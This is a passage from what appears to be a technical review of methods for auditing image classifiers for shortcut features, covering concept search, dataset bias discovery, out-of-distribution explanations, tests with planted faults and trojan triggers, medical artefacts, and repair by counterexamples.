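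The network had learned several of the valid concepts, but red skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "other", and rulers counted slightly more towards "melanoma". Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they removed the 40 channels, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer, that they had labelled as spurious, and did no further training. In the second, they discarded pictures with these artefacts, pasted artificial versions of the artefacts onto random pictures so that they no longer predicted the label, and retrained the network. Both repairs raised accuracy on clean pictures, especially for melanoma, where Dreyer and colleagues report a rise from 71.4% to 72.8%.

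Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. After the 40 channels were removed, a red tint still lowered accuracy on the non-melanoma pictures by over 20%. This drop is odd, because the red-skin channels had counted towards "other", so a tint should have made that answer more likely. Perhaps tinting the whole picture also changes the apparent colour of the lesion, which other channels use. The search found the right artefacts but not everything in the network that responds to them, so its results were more useful for guiding retraining than for choosing parts to remove.

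### Sorting the concepts in a dataset

An auditor can also search the training data for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a classifier. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, do this with a sparse autoencoder trained on the patch tokens of a CLIP transformer. They average each entry's activation over all of an image's patches to get one value per image, and GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, writes a short description of each entry.

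They then sort the entries separately for each class. A target concept is one that people need to recognise the class, such as a turtle's shell. All others are context concepts. To separate the two, they use the entry's activation to mask part of the picture and measure how the match with the class name changes. Let P be the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the class name. For each entry they average two ratios over the pictures of the class:

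necessity = P(whole picture) / P(picture without the concept)

sufficiency = P(concept alone) / P(whole picture)

The alignment score is the mean of necessity and sufficiency. Suppose pictures of sea turtles have a P of 0.30. Without the shell P falls to 0.20, and with the shell alone it is 0.27. The necessity is then 1.5, the sufficiency 0.9 and the score 1.2. Without the beach P is 0.29, and with the beach alone it is 0.18, which gives a score of 0.82. An entry counts as a target concept if its score is far enough above the average for the class.

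A context concept is a bias concept if its average amount in the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean of all context concepts. In ImageNet, about 75% of the pictures of leatherback turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater, so "beach" is a bias concept. The method also linked "mannequin" to necklaces, "bridegroom" to East Asian settings and, in a dataset of scenes, "ice skating rink" to New York City. Classes had 2.45 bias concepts on average.

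That number is a poor measure of how biased the datasets are. Most entries are presumably close to zero in any one class, so a few will nearly always exceed the limit. The rule also compares concepts only within a class, so it would flag a background that is equally common in every class, even though such a background can't help a classifier tell the classes apart.

Small marks have the opposite problem. Suppose a fifth of the pictures in a class have a watermark that covers 4 of 256 patches, with an amount of 8 per patch, and another fifth have a lawn that covers half the picture, with an amount of 1 per patch. Averaged over the class, the amount is 0.025 for the watermark and 0.1 for the lawn. The rule may miss the watermark because its average is a quarter of the lawn's, even though both appear in the same number of pictures.

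### How well the sorting works

Choi and Lim first tested whether the entries indicate what a picture contains. On six datasets with labelled objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions, they chose the best entry for each label, and the average F1 score was 0.72. Two captioning models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT, scored 0.43 and 0.58 when a language model decided whether their captions implied the label. The entries had an advantage because Choi and Lim used labelled training pictures to select each entry and its threshold. The entries also outlined objects better than the captioning models' attention maps did, although they are coarse and did worse on small objects.

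The main test used datasets in which each class has a known spurious attribute, such as the background in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. For each attribute, the methods retrieved the ten test pictures most strongly associated with it. The table gives the percentage of retrieved pictures that had the attribute. The three versions of NICO++ differ in how strongly the attribute correlates with the class in the training data.

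| Dataset | ConceptScope | ViG-Bias | FACTS | DOMINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| NICO++ 75 | 72.9 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 24.0 |
| NICO++ 90 | 73.1 | 66.7 | 60.8 | 24.0 |
| NICO++ 95 | 74.0 | 65.0 | 61.0 | 24.0 |

Waterbirds and CelebA are too easy to show which of the top three methods is best. ConceptScope is clearly ahead on NICO++, but about a quarter of the pictures it retrieves still lack the attribute. The other three methods train a classifier and look for groups of pictures on which it fails. ConceptScope doesn't need a classifier, so it can find a bias even if the test set has no pictures that would expose it. It therefore can't show whether a given classifier has learned the bias. For example, the deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC ignored the watermark in its training pictures,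 but a search of the dataset would still have flagged the watermark.

To connect the concepts to classifiers, Choi and Lim divided the ImageNet validation pictures of each class into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than average. They then measured the accuracy of 34 networks on each group. The general order, from best to worst, was:

1. strong target, strong bias
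2. strong target, weak bias
3. weak target, strong bias
4. weak target, weak bias

The first two groups differ mainly in the bias concept, and so do the last two. In both pairs, the networks did worse when the bias concept was weak, as expected if they relied on it. They did better on the second group than on the third, so the target concept seems to matter more. The order was the same for sketches of the ImageNet classes. The fourth group consists of concept-level outliers, so these results are some of the first evidence in this report that such images are harder for many networks. However, the images in a group may share other difficulties, such as small or partly hidden objects.

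### Retrieving several concepts from one picture

Ordinary image retrieval returns a single list of pictures that resemble the query overall. *Concept Retrieval* (Nizan, Shrout and Tal, 2025) defines a task that instead returns several sets of pictures, each sharing one concept with the query. For a picture of an astronaut in front of a planet, one set might show astronauts, another sunsets, and another people on a journey. The paper uses "concept" more broadly than most work on auditing, to include moods and themes. Its four requirements are that each set shows something present in the query, that all the pictures in a set have this in common, that they otherwise vary, and that the sets differ from one another.

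Their algorithm works on the embeddings of a large CLIP-type model:

1. Take all pictures whose cosine similarity to the query exceeds a threshold. Most of them share something with the query, but not all share the same thing.
2. For each of these neighbours, compute its similarity to all the others and fit two Gaussians to the values. If the neighbour shows one concept clearly, the pictures with that concept should form a group of high values and the rest a group of low ones. Choose the neighbour with the best separation, provided that both groups are large enough and the query is in the high one.
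3. Find the principal components of the high group and keep just enough to cover 25% of the variance. Project the query onto them, which removes most of what is unrelated to the concept, and retrieve the pictures closest to the result.
4. Subtract the same components from the tenth of the collection that best matches the concept, then return to the second step to find another concept.

With means μ and standard deviations σ, the separation in the second step is

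(μ_high − σ_high) − (μ_low + σ_low)

A neighbour with means of 0.8 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.1 scores (0.8 − 0.05) − (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.15. A neighbour with means of 0.7 and 0.55 and standard deviations of 0.1 for both groups scores (0.7 − 0.1) − (0.55 + 0.1) = −0.05, because its groups overlap.

Nizan and colleagues propose a measure for each requirement. Relevance compares the query's similarity to the extracted concept with its similarity to concepts from other pictures. Consistency is the length of the average embedding of a set, which is high when the embeddings point the same way. Variety within a set is the share of its variance that falls on the first few principal components. Difference between sets is (1 − s)/2, where s is a concept's cosine similarity to the nearest other concept. The table compares the method with k-means and with an ordinary ranked list cut into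 three parts.

| Measure | Concept retrieval | K-means | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Consistency | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Variety within a set | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Difference between sets | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The sets are clearly more varied than those of the other methods, but slightly less relevant. The measure of variety is doubtful because it depends on how the variance is distributed, not on how much there is. A set of nearly identical pictures that differ only in brightness would score close to 1.

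In a study by Nizan and colleagues with 32 people and 21 sets of pictures, three for each of seven query pictures, 95% recognised a common concept in the sets. When they saw the query, 79% said that it contained the concept at least partly, compared with 33% for a random picture and 41% for pictures retrieved by matching objects. The reported 90% agreement that the sets differed includes 23% who thought that only two of the three did.

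The sets show how the embedding model groups pictures, and a particular classifier may group them differently. If a search from a picture of a watermarked horse returns a set of pictures with lettering, the auditor knows that the collection contains such pictures and that the embedding model represents the lettering. To test whether the classifier relies on the lettering, the auditor would next compare its accuracy on marked and unmarked horses, or erase the marks. An auditor could also run the algorithm on the classifier's own activations, since the algorithm needs only vectors. Two other general-purpose encoders, CLIP and DINO, gave usable but weaker results. Whether it runs on embeddings or the classifier's activations, the algorithm could miss a rare shortcut, because it needs enough examples among the neighbours to form a second group and the auditor can't specify which concept to look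 for.

### Explaining why a detector flagged a picture

Detectors for out-of-distribution inputs usually return a number without a reason. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, look for a small set of concepts that accounts for a detector's verdicts. They describe a picture's activations by their scores on the concept vectors, and a small network rebuilds the activations from these scores. The classifier and the detector then run on the rebuilt activations. If the detector works as well as before, the concepts contain what it needs. The researchers call this detection completeness:

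completeness = (AUROC with rebuilt activations − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

If the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.82, the completeness is 0.32/0.40 = 0.8. Training also rewards concepts whose scores differ between accepted and rejected pictures, so people can see what sets the two groups apart.

Choi and colleagues tested five existing detectors, including softmax confidence, the energy score and the Mahalanobis method, on a classifier for 50 kinds of animals, using pictures of places and textures as the unfamiliar inputs. Concepts learned only to explain the classifier preserved nearly all of its accuracy, with a completeness of 0.98 to 0.99, but their detection completeness was only 0.67 to 0.77. The new training terms raised detection completeness to between 0.94 and 0.97. An auditor therefore can't assume that concepts which explain a classifier also explain its detector. Choi and colleagues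 also report a clearer separation between accepted and rejected pictures, but the scale is confusing. They define the score as the improvement over the older concepts, which should therefore score 0, yet they list those concepts at 0.44 to 0.69.

The method ranks concepts by their Shapley values, which average how much completeness a concept adds to every possible combination of the others. For pictures that the classifier labelled "dolphin", the two most important concepts for the energy score were dolphin-like skin and a wavy sea surface. Because the sea surface is context, the detector might reject a dolphin in an indoor pool. For "collie", the top two concepts were dog fur and an oval dog face. The detector wrongly accepted one picture from the collection of places as a collie, but the picture did contain dog fur. Such an error is more a problem with the test collection than with the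 detector. The method only explains a detector's decisions and doesn't improve them.

### Confident predictions without the usual concepts

Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, use concepts to do the detecting. They train a sparse autoencoder on the summary token of a vision transformer. For each class they pick the 20 entries with the highest average amounts, add up their directions and rescale the sum to length 1. The result, v, represents what normally accompanies the class. When the classifier assigns a new picture with activation h to class c, the method adds a little of v and measures the change in the class score:

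Δ = score_c(h + βv) − score_c(h)

A large increase marks the picture as unfamiliar. This works because the transformer normalises the activation before it computes the class scores, so adding more of the usual concepts has less effect on a picture that already has a lot of them. In a simplified version, normalisation divides a vector by its length, and the class score is the first coordinate of the result. With v = (1, 0) and β = 1, a typical picture at (4, 0) has a score of 1 before and after the change, so Δ is 0. A picture at (0, 4) moves to (1, 4), and its score rises from 0 to 0.24.

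The increase also depends on the size of the activation. A picture at (0, 2) has the same pattern as the one at (0, 4), but its score rises by 0.45. A high Δ may therefore mean that the usual concepts are missing, that the activation is weak overall, or both.

Chhetri and colleagues tested the method, CAPS, on three kinds of medical images and held out some conditions as unfamiliar. They compared it with 12 other detectors, some of which appear in the table. ViM combines activations with class scores, and NECO uses the geometry of the activations. The first number in each cell is the AUROC in percent. The second is the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better.

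| Method | Endoscopy | Retinal scans | Tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | 79.6 / 55.4 | 93.7 / 24.8 | 95.3 / 23.2 |
| Mahalanobis method | 84.1 / 40.7 | 90.2 / 28.5 | 93.5 / 26.4 |
| ViM | 82.6 / 40.7 | 89.8 / 28.7 | 93.6 / 25.7 |
| NECO | 60.0 / 71.9 | 84.8 / 36.4 | 94.7 / 23.8 |
| Energy score | 63.6 / 67.9 | 83.8 / 38.1 | 93.4 / 23.7 |
| Softmax confidence | 51.0 / 97.2 | 51.8 / 96.4 | 92.2 / 32.4 |

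CAPS was best on the retinal scans. Its lead on the tissue samples was small, and the researchers give no margins of error. On the endoscopy pictures it did worse than two older methods. They attribute this to the training set, whose 2,400 pictures may be too few to learn good concepts. The other training sets each had over 60,000. Even in the best case, nearly a quarter of the unfamiliar pictures went undetected.

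A clinical expert who did not know the labels looked at groups of pictures that strongly activated the same entry, and at misclassified unfamiliar pictures that hardly activated it. The expert named a feature that each group shared, such as the opening of the appendix, and noticed that the unfamiliar pictures lacked it. This supports the idea that the entries have a medical meaning. But Chhetri and colleagues had chosen the unfamiliar pictures for their low activation, so the check doesn't show how often a flag from CAPS means that a concept is missing.

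The "usual concepts" of a class can include its shortcuts. The features that the expert recognised included traces of bile and faecal staining, which may often accompany an organ without being part of it. If the vector for a class includes such staining, a clean picture may look less familiar than it should. Similarly, a "horse" vector that includes the watermark would make marked horses look normal, as with the prototypes in PCX.

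### Shortcuts in the embedding model itself

Most of these methods depend on CLIP or a similar model, which can have blind spots of its own. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that classifiers built on models trained without task labels inherit those models' shortcuts.

The medical example is a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays using embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model adapted to medical images. The X-rays came from two sources: a large older collection without COVID-19, and a newer one that included patients with and without it. Accuracy averaged over the two classes was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the newer collection alone, where the classifier labeled 40% of the negative cases as COVID-19. That 40% is imprecise because it comes from only 25 images.

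To find the cause, the researchers used BiLRP, a form of relevance propagation that explains why two pictures have similar embeddings. Similarity is measured by the dot product. If two pictures have the embeddings (2, 3) and (1, 3), their similarity is 2 + 9 = 11, and 9 of the 11 come from the second coordinate. BiLRP traces each coordinate's share back to the pixels of both pictures and shows which regions match. For two COVID-19 X-rays, the matching regions were written annotations. An auditor could also use BiLRP to check whether a picture retrieved by a concept search matches the query for the expected reason.

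General-purpose models also relied on irrelevant cues. CLIP rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. In pictures of fish, CLIP and two models trained on pictures alone, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people holding or accompanying the fish and hardly at all to the fish themselves. The table shows the percent accuracy of classifiers built on each model, first on the original pictures and then on pictures where the cue no longer helps. For trucks, the researchers added a logo to every picture, and for fish they kept only pictures with people and balanced the classes.

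| Model | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Kauffmann and colleagues trace these habits largely to the training method. Captions often mention names and faces, so detecting text and people helps CLIP. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is easy to match.

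Detectors that work directly on pixels also miss some outliers. One that flagged defective products by their distance to defect-free examples missed 4% of the defects. With a better method of shrinking the images, the detector missed 26%, because it had relied partly on fine noise that the new method smoothed away. In a 2020 study, Kauffmann and colleagues reduced this kind of reliance on the wrong features by combining several detectors.

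The fish results are the most worrying for concept search. Suppose a classifier has a channel for fish, and most of the pictures that activate it show an angler with a catch. CLIP may embed these pictures mainly as people. A search for "fish" would then miss the channel, and an auditor would list it as a spurious "person" channel. Cropping the pictures helps only if it removes the angler. How often this happens is unknown, because the fish results come from an older convolutional version of CLIP, while SemanticLens and ConceptScope use newer or larger ones.

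Other results also suggest that the choice of embedding model matters. In the SemanticLens user studies, how well computed similarity agreed with human judgements varied across four embedding models, and newer, stronger versions of CLIP agreed better. ConceptScope's F1 scores were only 0.55 for emotions and 0.57 for textures, against 0.83 for objects, and Choi and Lim say that CLIP's knowledge limits which concepts they can find. An empty search result is therefore weaker evidence that a texture is absent than that an object is absent.

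Repairing the embedding model can remove information that an auditor needs. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, and accuracy on the trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. This helps classify trucks, but an auditor looking for watermarks would need those channels.

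## Tests of whether audits find real faults

Researchers have evaluated concept methods with overlap scores, user studies, retrieval scores and AUROC. Each measures something different, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

| Question | Measures that help answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the concept match a human label? | Overlap with human outlines, naming and odd-one-out studies |
| Does the model use the concept? | Sensitivity of the class score, deleting or inserting the concept |
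| Does the ranking or flag pick the right pictures? | mAP@k, AUROC, share of flagged pictures that are faulty |
| Does the auditor find a fault not known beforehand? | Studies with a planted fault that participants don't know about |

The deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues fine-tuned hardly used the PASCAL VOC watermark. A concept vector might still outline the watermark perfectly, and ranking images by that vector might return only watermarked ones.

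The pointing game, which Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) describe in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, counts how often the most relevant pixel of a heatmap lies inside the labelled object. It assumes that a well-trained network uses the object itself. If a network recognises horses by a watermark, an accurate heatmap peaks on the watermark and counts as a miss. The score therefore measures whether heatmaps agree with people about what matters in an image, not whether they show what the network uses, and it penalises heatmaps that reveal this kind of fault.

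Tests of image rankings and outlier flags often use class labels in place of faults. PCX's AUROC scores and the mAP@k scores for local concept embeddings are two examples. ConceptScope's retrieval test used biases, but the researchers already knew about them.

### Planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real network, so it is hard to tell what an audit has missed. Researchers therefore plant a fault and check whether people can find it.

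In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown sky or bamboo without an animal, the network gave the answer that matched the background 97% of the time, so it had learned to rely on the backgrounds. Heatmaps from 15 explanation methods reflected this reliance, with a similarity of 0.78 to 0.98 to a heatmap of the background alone, where 1 means identical.

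The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling classifiers of dog breeds. Participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 when the classifier was sound, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the classifier anyway.

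Wrong labels were harder to see in the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared heatmaps for the same picture with a correct and an incorrect label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Participants firmly rejected a classifier trained this way, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they based this mostly on its wrong predictions.

In another test, which matters for methods based on concept relevance, they replaced the weights of a trained VGG-16 with random ones, starting at the top layer. Several methods that favour positive contributions, including one variant of relevance propagation, produced nearly the same heatmaps as before, although the network could no longer classify. Such heatmaps depend little on the layers that make the final decision. This may partly explain why PCX detected outliers less well with a composite that includes the z⁺-rule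 than with the ε-rule alone.

### Faults that nobody has named

The 2020 study tested mainly heatmaps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also tested TCAV, and compared auditors who knew of a possible shortcut with auditors who didn't. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog pictures. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the network assigned to other classes, and computed

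spurious score = share of these pictures that move to the linked class

If pasting in the tag switches the network's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of 200 X-rays, the score is 0.9. The researchers treated networks that scored above 0.85 as faulty and networks that scored below 0.1 for every signal as sound.

When the researchers gave TCAV the tag or the stripes as a concept, its scores revealed the faulty networks. It did not reveal the blur, even when they supplied blur as a concept. When they supplied only ordinary concepts, such as clinical features, the scores of faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly. TCAV therefore did not detect a shortcut that was missing from the auditor's list of concepts. This is an argument for methods that discover concepts, but the study did not test them.

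Heatmaps also produced false positives. In networks that ignored the tag, the similarity between the heatmap and an outline of the tag was still 0.41 to 0.81, depending on the task and method. TCAV was less prone to this error.

In the user study, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers told only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

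| Explanation | Sound, not told | Faulty, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants rejected the faulty classifier only if they had TCAV and had been warned about possible shortcuts. However, among participants with TCAV, the median rating was one point lower for the faulty classifier than for the other one, whether or not they had been warned. The warning lowered the median ratings of both classifiers by a point, so it may have made people more cautious rather than better at telling them apart, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. A neutral rating of 3 would probably not stop a hospital from using the classifier.

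*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and its subtitle says that some explanations "may be effective". It proposes a measure for unknown shortcuts that is comparable across all types of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues' results are harder to compare because they used a different similarity measure for each type. But even if an explanation changes when a network is faulty, a person still has to notice the change and recognise what it means.

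### Triggers that are missing from the auditor's pictures

Retrieval and outlier detection can only bring up pictures that are in the collection. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, studied faults that such a collection may not contain. They planted 12 triggers, each linked to a wrong class, in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet:

- Four were patches. For example, a smiley face anywhere in the picture made the network answer "bullfrog".
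- Four were styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, which led to "ice cream".
- Four were ordinary objects. A fork, for instance, led to "cicada".

The patches worked on 92% to 98% of validation pictures, the styles on 82% to 100%, and the objects on only 31% to 43%.

Casper and colleagues first gave 16 heatmap tools pictures containing a patch. Most located the patch hardly better than a simple edge detector did. They then tested nine tools that generate images to push the network towards the target class, and so need no pictures of the trigger. A thousand people, 100 for each tool and 100 for all nine combined, looked at these images and picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

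No single tool helped people find the trigger more than half of the time, and none worked for the styles in general. Showing the images from all nine tools together gave the best result, though not by a significant margin. CLIP did worse than people on the same test, which is a reason for caution about audits that rely on such a model to name concepts. Images generated for the ten inner channels that most increased the target class helped less than images generated for the class itself.

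One of the better tools combines generated images with concept retrieval. It first generates patches that fool the network, then uses the network's activations to find the most similar patches in a collection of natural images. It pastes these natural patches into other pictures and keeps the patches that cause the most errors. The auditor doesn't have to think of a concept, because the generated patch serves as the query. Natural images are easier for people to describe than generated ones.

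These results may still be too favourable. Casper and colleagues point out that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, so they could be much easier to find than ordinary faults. An auditor also has no list of eight options to choose from. But an auditor with access to the training data would have an advantage over the participants. The researchers added patches to 1 in 3,000 training pictures. If that rate applies to each patch, about 430 of ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures contain the smiley face, all labelled "bullfrog". A class normally has about 1,280 pictures, so roughly a quarter of the enlarged class would show the patch, and an auditor could find it by looking through some of the class's pictures.

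A later competition used the same benchmark. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that its entries set a new record, but that helping people diagnose such triggers reliably is still difficult.

### Artefacts in medical data

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts already present in medical data: plasters, rulers and skin markers in photographs of skin, insertion tubes in endoscopy pictures, and pacemakers in chest X-rays. They also planted four artefacts: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, a timestamp, extra brightness, and noise in heart recordings.

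The researchers searched for unusual predictions by clustering relevance, and for unusual channels by comparing how channels behave. Their findings depended on the method. In a ResNet50 trained to detect melanoma, clustering the pixel heatmaps revealed the black circle, which is always in the same place, but left pictures with rulers scattered across the whole map. Those pictures formed a group only when the researchers clustered the relevance of channels in a deeper layer. This fits Delzer and Bender's finding that SpRAy performs poorly when the shortcut is complex.

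Comparing channels also revealed rulers and two features that were not on the researchers' list of artefacts, white hair and a bluish tint. The timestamp and the noise did not stand out clearly as unusual channels. Pahde and colleagues explain that an artefact that dominates the network's decisions may not appear as an outlier, and recommend examining prototypes with PCX in such cases. Extra brightness was hard to see among the channels but easy to detect with SpRAy or PCX.

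The researchers conclude that the methods detected all the artefacts, but they knew what most of the artefacts looked like when they inspected the clusters. A doctor or developer without this knowledge might mistake a cluster of pictures with rulers for a group of large lesions.

For retrieval, Pahde and colleagues fitted a concept vector to each artefact with a linear classifier, as in TCAV, and ranked new images by their scores on that vector. These vectors generally did better than the best single channel. Vectors from late layers, but not early ones, could retrieve pacemakers.

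The ranking also exposed missing labels. Among pictures not labelled as containing a ruler or a pacemaker, examples from the top 1% did contain one. AUROC therefore understates how good the ranking is, because each unlabelled ruler or pacemaker near the top counts as a mistake. Pahde and colleagues suggest correcting such labels, fitting the vector again and repeating the search.

Agreement with human outlines can be misleading. In every layer tested, the region the method located overlapped little with the black circle, because the networks responded mainly to the circle's border. An auditor who relied on the overlap score might reject a vector that correctly represents what the network uses.

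### From a detector's score to a review list

Suppose a collection has 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are faulty. A detector flags 80% of the faulty pictures and 5% of the sound ones, which comes to 80 faulty pictures and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 sound ones. The auditor has to review 575 pictures, and only about 14% of them are faulty.

If the scores of faulty and sound pictures follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.96. Because AUROC compares pictures in pairs, it does not depend on how many there are of each kind. The composition of the review list does:

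| Faulty pictures among 10,000 | Faulty, flagged | Sound, flagged | Faulty share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |

A test set with equal numbers of pictures with and without faults can make a detector look much more practical than it is. Pahde and colleagues report both AUROC and average precision, which, unlike AUROC, falls when faults are rare.

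A list of 575 pictures can save a lot of work even if only 80 of them (14%) are faulty, because a random selection of the same size would contain about 6 faulty ones. How useful the list is also depends on the kind of fault. If the 80 pictures share a watermark, the auditor needs to notice it only once and can then search for the rest. If they have unrelated labelling errors, the auditor has to recognise each one. Someone who overlooks half of them will find 40, so the audit catches 40% of the faults even though the detector catches 80%.

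### Searching for groups of mistakes

An auditor can also start from the model's mistakes and look for what they have in common. High average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. *Demonstration of VCR* (Xu, Dhanani and colleagues, 2024) cites differences of up to 20% in object recognition between pictures from countries with different income levels, where the same objects appear in different surroundings.

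Earlier methods, including Domino (2022), fit a mixture of Gaussians to representations of whole pictures. Each Gaussian collects similar pictures, and the auditor inspects those in which the model makes many mistakes. Xu and colleagues argue that this doesn't carry over well to object detectors, because a detector's error concerns one object and what is near it. Their method, VCR, works on segments instead:

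1. The Segment Anything Model divides each picture into segments, and a relative of CLIP represents each segment by a vector.
2. K-means groups the segments into concepts, and each concept gets the closest label from a list.
3. A table records, for each object, which concepts overlap with its bounding box, along with the box's size, its shape and how many other boxes overlap with it.
4. A search algorithm goes through combinations of these properties and reports how often each occurs and how far its accuracy differs from the average.

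A search might return the group "three person segments, no car, three to five overlapping boxes". If detectors are 55% accurate on such objects and 80% accurate overall, the difference is −25 points. The auditor can merge concepts, rename them or change how many there are, then run the search again. Xu and colleagues demonstrate the software on everyday and driving scenes but do not measure how many of the groups it reports are real weaknesses.

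With so many combinations, some groups will look bad by chance. If a detector is right 80% of the time regardless of what the picture shows, about 25 of 10,000 unrelated groups of 50 objects will have an accuracy of 62% or less. An auditor should therefore measure the accuracy of a suspicious group again on new pictures.

People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a group that is real. For example, they may conclude that a model fails at night because a method found 50 pictures, nearly all taken at night, on which the model's accuracy is 50%. If its accuracy on all 1,000 night pictures is 78%, close to the average of 80%, the cause must be something narrower, such as glare from headlights. An auditor can check a conclusion by testing it on every picture it describes, including those outside the group. This is easier with VCR than with a mixture of Gaussians because VCR's groups have explicit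 conditions.

Searching for mistakes would miss a watermark that appears only on horses, because it leads to correct answers. Concept retrieval could still find it.

### Confirming a suspected fault

A suspicious cluster or ranking gives the auditor a hypothesis about which feature the classifier relies on. The most direct test is to remove that feature from an image, or insert it into another, and see whether the prediction changes. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues is an insertion test.

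Li and colleagues point out that an edited picture may be so unlike the training data that the prediction changes even if the edit removes something irrelevant. A control edit helps to separate this effect from the effect of the removed content. Suppose that erasing a watermark lowers the probability of "horse" from 0.90 to 0.30, while erasing an equally large patch of grass lowers it to 0.85. Most of the first drop must then come from the loss of the watermark.

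The next test uses unedited pictures, which the auditor has to match for everything else that might affect accuracy. Suppose a network recognises 95% of horses in close-ups and 70% of distant ones, whether or not the picture has a watermark. If 80% of the watermarked pictures are close-ups but only 20% of the unmarked ones are, its accuracy will be 90% with the watermark and 75% without it. The watermark appears to raise accuracy by 15 points, but the difference disappears when the auditor compares close-ups with close-ups.

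### Repairing the model and measuring again

If the diagnosis is right, a repair that targets the feature should improve accuracy on pictures where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Ordinary test accuracy may not show this improvement. In a dataset of rat ovarian follicles, for example, growing follicles are usually larger than primordial ones, but biologists tell them apart by their cell layers. The dataset has 776 small and 155 large primordial follicles, and 117 small and 459 large growing ones. A rule based on size alone would be right for 1,235 of the 1,507 pictures, or 82%. Its average accuracy over the four groups would be 50%, because it would classify all the small primordial and large growing follicles correctly and all the others incorrectly.

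*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses this average to evaluate repairs. Its method makes automatic edits like those Delzer and Bender describe, which change the classifier's answer. A "teacher" then decides whether each edit changed the feature that defines the class. If so, the edited picture gets the new label. Otherwise, it keeps the old one. The researchers add these pictures to the training data, retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

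The table gives the average group accuracy, in percent, of the method and others on five datasets: artificial squares, smiling faces with a copyright tag, blond hair linked to gender, tissue samples from different hospitals, and the follicles. In the first four, the shortcut was strongly correlated with the label, and 1,000 pictures were available.

| Method | Squares | Smiles | Hair | Tissue | Follicles |
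|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| General image variations | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Reweighting the last layer | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Penalising the shortcut's concept vector | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Counterexamples | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

Counterexamples did best on four of the five datasets, though only narrowly for hair. Penalising the concept vector did better on the fifth, the tissue samples. General variations of the pictures helped little or not at all in most cases, so the gains came mainly from addressing the shortcut. A control experiment with the squares supports this, since the classifier fell to the level of guessing when the teacher accepted or rejected pictures at random.

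The comparison is less realistic than the results suggest. The methods that reweight groups or use concept vectors used perfect labels showing which pictures contained the shortcut. The counterexample method did not use these labels, but in most experiments its teacher was another network trained on data without the artificial correlation. An auditor who had such a network would have little need to repair the faulty one. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but the researchers tested this only on the squares, with a weaker correlation.

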